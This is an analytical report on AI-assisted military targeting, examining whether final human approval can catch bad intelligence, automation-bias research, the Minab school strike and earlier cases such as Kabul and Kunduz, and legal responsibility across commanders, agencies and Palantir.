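In a similar search, NATO members already use AI to scan millions of square miles of sea several times a day for tankers that illegally transfer Russian oil, the alliance's head of digital transformation told the Journal. No staff could do that by eye, but a person can look at the picture of a suspicious tanker before anybody acts on it.

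Checking flags takes people and time, however, and several military officials told the Journal they worried about staff relying too much on AI, a habit they summed up as "The computer said to do this." Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University, said the safeguards against this are "underinvested in now". In the ship case, the chatbot searched several large collections at once, which no person could have done quickly. The analyst still had to find the suspicious item in the manifest and ask somebody who knew the equipment what it was for.

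## Can a human approval at the end replace a check at the start?

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship shortly before it was due to begin, so a late check can work. Defenders of targeting software often argue that such a check is enough, because the software only makes suggestions and a bad input does no harm unless a person approves the result. The Army's targeting manual, which Global Security Review cites, makes commanders the final authority on what to attack and how much risk to accept.

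US policy partly relies on the same idea. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyzes intelligence or recommends targets. They think such software has escaped attention because people wrongly assume it leaves human judgment intact.

A commander can refuse any strike, whatever the software recommends, but needs some sign of a problem to know which ones to refuse. A false attribution or an old record often gives no such sign.

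### What an approver can still see

An approver usually has a location, a short description of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a lawyer's advice, and may also have live video. The table shows how much this information helps the approver catch different kinds of error.

| Error | What the approver sees | Can the approver catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A brother now uses the suspect's phone | A man at the phone's location | Rarely |
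| Software mistranslated a call | A summary in the approver's language | Only by going back to the recording |
| A military building has become a school | A building at the right coordinates | Sometimes, if recent images show a playground |
| The target has left the house | The last known location | Yes, if somebody checks again |
| Children have just walked into the area | Live video | Yes, if somebody notices them |

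The last two errors arise after intelligence has entered the system, so no check at the start could find them. Even an army that vetted every intercept perfectly would still need somebody to check the target before a strike.

The first three are much harder to find at the end. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, but only 30 of these look wrong on the approver's screen. An approver who catches all 30 still lets 70 errors through, and one who catches half of them lets 85 through. More time or better concentration can reduce the number from 85 to 70 but no further, because the remaining 70 look just like correct targets on the screen.

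To find such errors, the approver would have to reopen the recording, the old images or the phone's history. The approver would then be doing the check that somebody should have done at the start, with less time and perhaps without knowing the language. In the ship case, officials did re-examine the report, but they had only one ship to consider.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety audits, doubts that people double-checking an AI's work can catch every mistake. She says in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Is Learning to Spy for the US Military* that having a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation".

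### How time pressure and trust affect approval

The more targets officers have to approve in a day, the less time they can spend on each. Just Security reports that the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day were ten times as many as US forces could process before Maven. If ten officers had each spent 12 hours on approvals that day, they would have had about seven minutes per target. With 100 targets, they would have had 72 minutes for each. Staff had prepared many of the targets earlier, so this comparison covers only the final approval.

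New proposals can also arrive as fast as officers deal with the old ones. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply rely on the machine.

The 20-second reviews an officer described in Gaza would be an extreme example. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. But the Washington Post investigation they cite also described periods of minimal checking.

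Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from software (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the software gave no alert (an error of omission). As an example of omission, CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab. Errors of omission may be harder for an approver to avoid, because nothing on the screen prompts a question.

Good software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Whether more errors get through depends on how much the software improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and wary officers catch 60, so 40 get through. A better version makes only 50 errors, but the officers have come to trust it and catch five, so 45 get through. If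 the software made only ten errors, fewer would get through than at first, even if nobody checked.

Congress heard similar concerns on September 16, 2026. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They said people have less time to intervene as AI does more to identify and recommend targets.

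The hearing had no witnesses from the Pentagon or from a company that makes the software, so it gives a good idea of critics' concerns but adds little evidence about how US officers approve targets.

Three months earlier, one of these organizations, Human Rights Watch, had asked governments in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) to keep the speed and scale of military systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". It also asked them to ensure that life-and-death decisions formally made by a person are not automated in practice.

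### Experiments with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft on their own, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The descriptions of the adviser varied, so that only some participants thought it was highly competent.

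This design can distinguish automation bias from its opposite, algorithm aversion. Participants show automation bias when they give up a correct answer because the algorithm disagrees, and algorithm aversion when they keep a wrong answer despite the algorithm's good advice.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

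If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more prone to automation bias than no course. The number of Maven users doubled between January and September 2026, so many may know just enough to be overconfident. If how an adviser is described can influence people, officers who keep hearing how well Maven performs may also accept its proposals more readily.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to future officers. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to take it, and 236 completed it. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the sample wasn't limited to students interested in technology. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study.

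In the test, the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Either result had been plausible, because officers who feel pressure to act quickly might rely on a machine, while military training and lessons about AI might make them more careful.

This is the best direct evidence against the idea that soldiers follow a computer's recommendations without question. But the comparison doesn't show that training made the difference. The public had taken the test by mid-2023, and the cadets took it two years later, when young people had much more experience with chatbots. The public sample also came from nine countries, and cadets who volunteer for a survey may be more careful than those who don't. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Kahn and colleagues call the findings limited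 and say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

A more basic difference from a real approval is that the participants in this test made their own identification before they got any advice, so they could compare the two. An officer who receives a man's name and the location of his phone usually has no opinion of his own to compare. Even a person with perfectly calibrated trust can't tell which of 100 equally plausible names is wrong.

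*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much choice a person needs to feel responsible. In the experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available, or only four, two or one.

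In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among those the AI left available, so people with one option made the best decisions. They were also the fastest. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. Afterward, people with one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Whether the others had two, four or six options made no significant difference.

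The group with one option is the most like an officer who can only approve or reject a proposal. Across all groups, people rejected every available action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. This doesn't show that officers would rarely refuse a strike, because rejecting every action couldn't save the drone, whereas refusing a strike keeps people alive. The participants were also amateurs, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how thoroughly they checked.

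Still, the experiment suggests a problem with using approval as a safeguard. An army wants the approver to feel responsible so that they look for mistakes. If the software presents one target, one weapon and a few minutes to decide, the approver may feel less responsible, even though the rules require a human decision. Faas and colleagues found that a second real option was enough to avoid this effect. Letting officers send the case back for more evidence instead of attacking now might do the same, as long as they are really free to do so.

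### People vet badly too

Supporters of these systems can reply that people made terrible mistakes long before software proposed any targets. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgment. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported it was descending toward them.

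Relying on machines has also led to mistakes in such situations. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to failures in the system's tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of accepting its automatic settings. Because less trust in the computer would probably have prevented these deaths, while more would probably have saved the airliner, telling officers to trust software more or less won't help unless they know when it tends to be wrong.

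The Kabul drone strike of August 29, 2021, is a stronger example of bad human vetting. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. US staff had intelligence that attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla in another attack. They followed one such car with drones for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, at first called the strike "righteous".

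The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization. The missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. Observers had seen him stop at a building they associated with Islamic State, and they mistook the water containers he later loaded into the car for explosives.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Drone video showed a child near the car two minutes before the missile was launched, although Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to question their conclusions.

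According to public accounts, people made the decisive judgments in Kabul, and they had much more than 20 seconds. The long surveillance seems to have made them more certain but no more accurate. Once they believed that the car belonged to an attacker, they interpreted each stop and container to fit that belief.

The New York Times found that such mistakes were common. In December 2021 it published reporter Azmat Khan's review of more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of possible civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In one case, staff saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position, and the object turned out to be a child.

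In its own assessments, the military listed misidentification as a factor in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Military investigators had rarely visited the sites or interviewed survivors, so they had little chance of discovering that the military had attacked the wrong people.

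Nearly all these strikes took place before Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017, so they are strong evidence that targeting was unreliable even before the software arrived. But officers approved these strikes too, which weakens the case for relying on final approval.

### Would automated cross-checks have caught these errors?

In Kabul, software could have helped in at least three ways, the simplest of which was to show how weak the original clue was. White Corollas are among the most common cars in the city. If there were 10,000 of them and the attackers had one, the chance that any particular white Corolla was theirs would be one in 10,000. Staff needed much better evidence than color and model to link a car to the attackers.

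Software could also have compared the car's stops with a list of aid organizations' offices and homes. A message that the driver had just spent hours at an aid group's office would have given the team an innocent explanation to consider. This would have worked only if the office was on a list that the software could search.

Image recognition might also have detected the child. Unlike a person, a program doesn't get tired or focus on the driver because it expects him to be a terrorist. But it can miss a small figure in a courtyard, and the alert would have come with only two minutes left, which is enough time to hold fire but not to identify the driver.

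All three checks would have given the team information it didn't have or hadn't noticed. A program that scored the car from the team's own evidence would have been a dependent check, like the one in the invented territory, and the team could have counted its score as another reason to fire.

Recognition software might have labeled the "heavy object" in the Iraq and Syria files as a person. But it could not have detected families inside buildings, and much of the video was too short or too poor to show what was there. The files would also be bad for testing a targeting program, because their wrong labels would hide its errors.

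The argument that people vet badly is a good reason to add automated cross-checks, but a much weaker reason to drop the first human check, because these programs depend on lists, labels and addresses that somebody has to get right. An initial human check can also fail, as the repeated reviews of the Minab record did.

### Barisha and the first years of Maven

In one early case, a correct result from software led to a disputed strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, two men were driving their friend Barakat home from work at an olive press. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

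The attack killed Barakat's two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told NPR that they had been having fun and had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the way. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. As far as we know, the software correctly detected a vehicle. It didn't establish who was inside, which was what mattered, and a commander in the middle of a raid had very little time to find out. Without Maven, the people watching might not have noticed the car. Final approval can therefore become harder when software finds more objects, because somebody has to decide what each one is.

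The same investigation looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived at a base used by US special forces in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures that Airwars collected:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
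| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. If this rate hadn't changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate for the other 19.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The death counts are minimums, and a few very deadly strikes can greatly affect them.

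The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The government also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. These changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any new software.

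The timing doesn't allow a clean comparison either. The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the strict and loose rules. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 later strikes used Maven. Bot Mutiny quotes The Intercept's own warning that it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

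For these reasons, the headline of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct about the order of events, but the evidence doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The article's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is better supported. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia data don't support this claim but can't refute it.

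According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. Those figures describe the earliest versions and do not show how well the current software works. They may not apply even to Somalia in 2017, since the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country.

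A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, in the same area and under the same rules. The military may not have the records needed for this comparison. When asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

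## Who is responsible when the input was wrong?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An officer who prepares a strike list can therefore break this rule, not just the commander who signs it. But the article doesn't mention the people who collect intelligence or maintain databases.

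### Who is bound by the duty to verify

The treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, under Article 50. Article 52 makes a similar presumption for places that normally have a civilian use, such as homes and schools.

More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, including Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. These three are bound only by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as part of customary law. The United States therefore has the duty too, although states disagree about details such as how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain, for example, ratified the treaty with a statement that only "substantial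 doubt" counts.

Until July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Since then, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders must make this judgment in good faith.

A presumption that applies only when there is doubt gives little protection against a wrong database entry. The Minab record listed a naval facility, so staff who trusted it had no reason to doubt that the site was a military objective. The duty to verify matters more in such cases because it applies even when staff have no doubt.

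### What is feasible when the attacker sets the pace

Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. They disagree about whether those circumstances include a shortage of time that the attacker created.

Commanders can argue that speed was a military necessity, because a slower start would have given Iran time to launch its missiles. The law doesn't require an army to give up surprise. Officers at the time were also looking at 1,000 entries, not just the one school that people focus on now.

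The United States chose both the date and the number of targets, so it created any shortage of time to verify them. If an army could use such a shortage as an excuse, its duty to verify would weaken every time it bought faster software. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which the Just Security analysis reads as a duty throughout planning, not just at approval. The analysis finds the use of such old data hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible, because the building couldn't move and unclassified satellite images showed that it had changed.

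The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose a commander lists 1,000 buildings and staff have time to check 200 properly. They can't feasibly check the whole list, but they could check any particular building on it, and the commander could feasibly limit the attack to the 200 they check. To justify attacking one of the other 800, the commander needs a reason why the attack can't wait, such as a launcher preparing to fire. There will rarely be such a reason for an old building in a naval compound. This reading fits Article 57 better, because the duty concerns the objectives an army is going to attack, and an army can usually leave one out.

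### When relying on a database or a score is reasonable

No commander can personally check every fact in a target file, so the law has to allow some reliance on other people's work. That is a fair defense for any Minab reviewer who, as Albergotti's account suggests, saw only the record and one picture. It is a weaker defense for the senior officers who reportedly approved old targets despite warnings that the data might be out of date.

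Israeli officers using Lavender had been told that about 90 percent of its results were correct, so they knew that roughly one man in ten was on the list by mistake. Neither the treaty nor customary law sets a percentage of doubt at which an army must treat somebody as a civilian. An officer could argue that every method leaves some doubt and that human analysts might do no better.

This would be a serious argument if the officers had no way to learn more, but they could have listened to a recent call or checked a man's job. An army must do what is feasible to reduce the doubt before it asks whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, and an officer who stops after 20 seconds hasn't done what is feasible.

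### Why an honest mistake is usually no war crime

An attack on a school can violate the law of war without being a war crime, because a war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects. An officer who believes a building is a naval facility doesn't intend to attack a school, even if the belief results from carelessness. Just Security concludes that a strike based on an old database entry falls well short of this crime if nobody involved knew about the school.

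The ICC would also need jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the court could hear a case about Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction. It has jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine joined the statute in 2015.

The main dispute is about recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* counts serious violations committed recklessly as war crimes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly held in 2003 that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and ICC judges have generally read this as excluding recklessness. An officer who acted recklessly could therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Rome Statute.

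The legal researcher Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but a gross failure can be evidence that somebody acted with intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the people who chose the target at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

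That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Anyone who examined the images would have seen a school, but we don't know that anyone involved in the strike did examine them. Failing to look suggests negligence. But Bo was writing in March, and in July CNN reported that senior officers had bypassed the warnings, which strengthens the argument for recklessness. These officers accepted a known risk, even if they didn't know it involved a school.

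The risk seems more serious for a whole target list than for a single target. If, as assumed earlier, one old record in 500 wrongly lists a school or clinic as military, the risk for any one building is 0.2 percent, which may not seem reckless. A commander who approves 1,000 such records, however, has about an 86 percent chance of hitting at least one school or clinic. The commander can be fairly sure that the list contains a mistake without having reason to suspect any particular entry.

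Criminal courts normally examine the particular attack. They have good reason not to treat a commander's knowledge that some entries on a target list are wrong as intent to kill civilians. Any large bombing campaign will foreseeably kill some civilians by mistake, so every commander of one would then be a criminal. A narrower rule would count only the risk that a commander could have removed with a feasible check and chose not to, which includes some of the risk at Minab.

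The interval between the missiles could also matter. If officers learned after the first explosion that children were in the building and could still have stopped the next missile, they can't use the old record to excuse what followed. Just Security raises this as a question for the investigation and doesn't claim that anybody knew.

### What each person controls and can be charged with

According to the same analysis, a dereliction-of-duty charge under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, is more promising for Minab than a war-crimes charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the service member intended to hit a school.

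The table applies this and the other forms of responsibility to the people and organizations involved in a US strike.

| Who | What they control | What they may face | Why responsibility may pass to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | The recording, the selector and the notes on the source | Discipline, or a dereliction charge if in uniform | Often doesn't know that anyone will use the item for a strike |
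| Database owner | The record, its corrections and its warnings | Dismissal or reprimand of staff | Doesn't decide what to attack |
| Software company | What users see, and which alerts the software can give | Loss of contracts, and in rare cases a lawsuit | The customer supplies the data and makes the decisions |
| Analyst | The attribution and the target file | Discipline, or a dereliction charge if in uniform | Depends on the records and the time available |
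| Commander | The pace, the target list and the decision to strike | Removal from command, a dereliction charge or, with proof of intent, a war-crimes charge | Relied on the agency's record and a lawyer's advice |
| State | The whole process | A duty to compensate, and claims by other states | May deny that it broke the law, and usually can't be sued without its consent |

Many intelligence staff are civilians, and Just Security notes that Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members. If a civilian and a sergeant made the same mistake, only the sergeant could face a court-martial. An agency can still discipline civilians. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

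The military lawyer who reviewed the Minab target is also hard to blame if the file looked lawful. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 but recorded it only in a separate tool is an even harder case. If a rule required a formal correction, failing to send one might count as dereliction. But punishing the only person known to have noticed the school would teach other analysts that it is safer to write nothing down.

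These people can all escape responsibility because none of them knew all the relevant facts. The analyst knew about the school but not about the strike, which came nearly seven years later. As far as we know, the commanders who knew about the strike were unaware of the school. A criminal court needs one person who had both the knowledge and the duty to act on it, and in an organization these can easily belong to different people.

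A state is responsible for what all its agencies and forces do, so it can't divide responsibility among them. Human Rights Watch argues that the Minab school strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" and that the United States owes full reparation, including compensation. On a strict reading of the law, a school is a civilian object whatever the attacker believed, so the strike was a violation. The United States holds that a strike is not a violation if the attacker reasonably believed, in good faith, that the target was military. Even then, failing to verify the target can be a separate violation.

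Victims have few ways to enforce any of this. The US law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise from combat or abroad. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) agrees that only willful acts should lead to criminal liability but argues that this leaves a loophole for accidents. Neither domestic nor international law guarantees accident victims a remedy, and without consequences the military has less reason to learn from its mistakes. Crootof proposes a separate system for compensating civilians that wouldn't require proof of a crime.

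States sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice, partly under a treaty with the United States that is no longer in force.

### Palantir's position on blame

Palantir denies that its Maven software caused the Minab strike and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. Louis Mosley, who runs the company in Britain and Europe, described its general position in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. He said responsibility for how customers use Maven's output must remain "with the military organisation". Asked about officers who might rubber-stamp the software's suggestions under time pressure, he said militaries set the policy and "that's not our role". The Pentagon, citing operational security,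 declined to tell the BBC who would be responsible if something went wrong.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blamed human error for Minab in an October interview on *Face the Nation* (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). In March, he had given the technology much of the credit for the pace of the war. "How do you do 2,000 strikes in 48 hours?" he asked, and credited the sophistication of the technology combined with the quality of the service members (Fox News, *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*).

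Both statements can be true, since good software can speed up the use of bad data. Palantir has a strong case about the label, because the DIA kept the record and no public evidence suggests that the company changed it. But "human error" could mean a mistake by the person who left the record unchanged, the officer who bypassed the warnings, or an engineer who made a 13-year-old entry look the same as one from last week.

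Palantir's responsibility for how Maven handled the record depends on facts the Pentagon hasn't published. According to the Asser Institute, such platforms let planners choose their data sources and can flag old data. If Maven could flag old data and Central Command (CENTCOM) didn't use that function, the failure was mainly the military's. If CENTCOM had turned it on and no alert appeared, Palantir would have much more to explain. If Maven never had the function, investigators should ask why some staff expected an alert and what Palantir had told them.

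Palantir accepts some responsibilities. In a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it lists four ways it reduces human rights risks: building privacy into its products, assessing customers before work begins, reviewing new uses, and responding to concerns about how others use its products. None of these directly covers the accuracy of a customer's data, but reviewing a new use could include asking what happens when the target records are old.

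TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November, Palantir was emphasizing the protection of civilians. If the company wants credit when its software protects civilians, it can't hold the customer solely responsible when the software fails to protect them.

Suing Palantir would be difficult. Crootof writes that military contractors don't bear the usual liability for defective products, so their main incentive to make dependable ones is the hope of future contracts. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition could matter if a company knew its alerts were unreliable and didn't tell the government.

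The supplier of the language model is one step further from the strike. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that US forces were using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude didn't draw up target lists. Bo also thinks Claude was probably not the main cause at Minab. Iran has nevertheless demanded accountability for the use of Maven and Claude in the war, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026).

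### Does the policy on autonomous weapons cover Maven?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't fill this gap. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Maven falls outside this definition because a person formally makes the choice, although a guest in PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare* questioned how much oversight there really is.

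The directive describes identifying potential targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. These sound a lot like Maven's functions, but Maven is a separate planning system. Classifying it as part of a weapon wouldn't change much, because semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the senior review.

A senior review identifies the officials who judged a system ready for use, so after a mistake, investigators can ask them what they tested and what they knew. Without such a review, it may be unclear who accepted the risk that a targeting system would present old records as current.

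Sometimes the military can't say whether software was involved in a strike. In February 2024, a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing nearby. That month, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for more than 85 strikes carried out the same night as the strike on the car. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85.

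The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a condolence letter almost a year later. The letter didn't explain the strike, and his brother said the family received no compensation. This case doesn't show that Maven made a mistake, but if nobody can reconstruct what the software contributed, its maker can't be held responsible for an error or cleared of one. Audit logs could preserve this information.

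### The unreleased Minab inquiry

An initial military inquiry had pointed to US forces by March 5, less than a week after the school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's September investigation. By mid-March, the United States had opened a formal investigation, described in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

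A general from outside CENTCOM led that investigation and sent findings to CENTCOM in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an official told CNN the Pentagon then needed more time because the mistakes went back years. That is plausible, given how long the record had been wrong. In June, the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). In July, a Pentagon official said it was ongoing, and in late September Erfan described the internal review as still unreleased.

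CNN's sources gave two explanations for why the DIA's usual intelligence review still hadn't begun by early July. One said the DIA couldn't work at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had been "obliterated". The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

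The first explanation would justify a delay but not a cancellation. If the second is right, the agency that kept the wrong record also had reason to fear the consequences of explaining the error. The Jerusalem Post cites only one source for this motive, so it remains uncertain.

Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. On June 24, months after the preliminary finding, he said, "I don't think it was us." An official who publishes the full findings would have to contradict him.

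On July 13, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to publish an unclassified account within a week, brief Congress and present a plan to prevent another such strike. Stewart and Ali report that the senators' letter calls Minab potentially the worst US civilian casualty incident since 1991, when US bombs killed more than 400 civilians in a shelter in Iraq. In March, Human Rights Watch had called for a hearing and asked the government to publish the findings and discipline or prosecute those responsible.

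The senators' letter can't force the Pentagon to answer. A committee with majority support could issue a subpoena, and Congress could attach conditions to the money for Maven or the target databases. The Pentagon has legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, such as how it collects intelligence on Iran's navy. But it could explain, without revealing much about its sources, how long the record was wrong, who had the authority to correct it and why officers bypassed the warnings.

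### What followed the Kunduz hospital strike

The military was more open about an earlier mistake. On October 3, 2015, a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which the Taliban held. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they chose a nearby compound that seemed to match the description. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without a full briefing.

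President Obama apologized within days of the attack on the hospital. In April 2016, General Joseph Votel, then head of CENTCOM, presented the findings, and the military released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative punishments ranging from removal from command to reprimands and retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. Votel said that some of them had violated the law of armed conflict but that this wasn't a war crime because they hadn't attacked the hospital intentionally.

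The military also offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Doctors Without Borders criticized the lack of prosecutions and asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

Kunduz is a modest standard for accountability, because the military investigated itself and many people would consider a reprimand a light punishment for 42 deaths. Even so, the public had a detailed account in less than seven months, whereas almost seven months after Minab, reporters were still learning about the investigation from anonymous officials.

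The Kunduz investigators also had an easier task. Most of the decisive errors happened in one night, so they could identify the crew, the troops on the ground and the officers at headquarters. The Minab record had been wrong for about nine years, and some of the people who handled it may have left the service. Military law sets a five-year limit on most charges, including dereliction. If a service member failed to pass on the 2019 note that year, the deadline for prosecuting that failure had probably passed before the missiles hit the school.

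## What would make vetting work at the speed of these systems?

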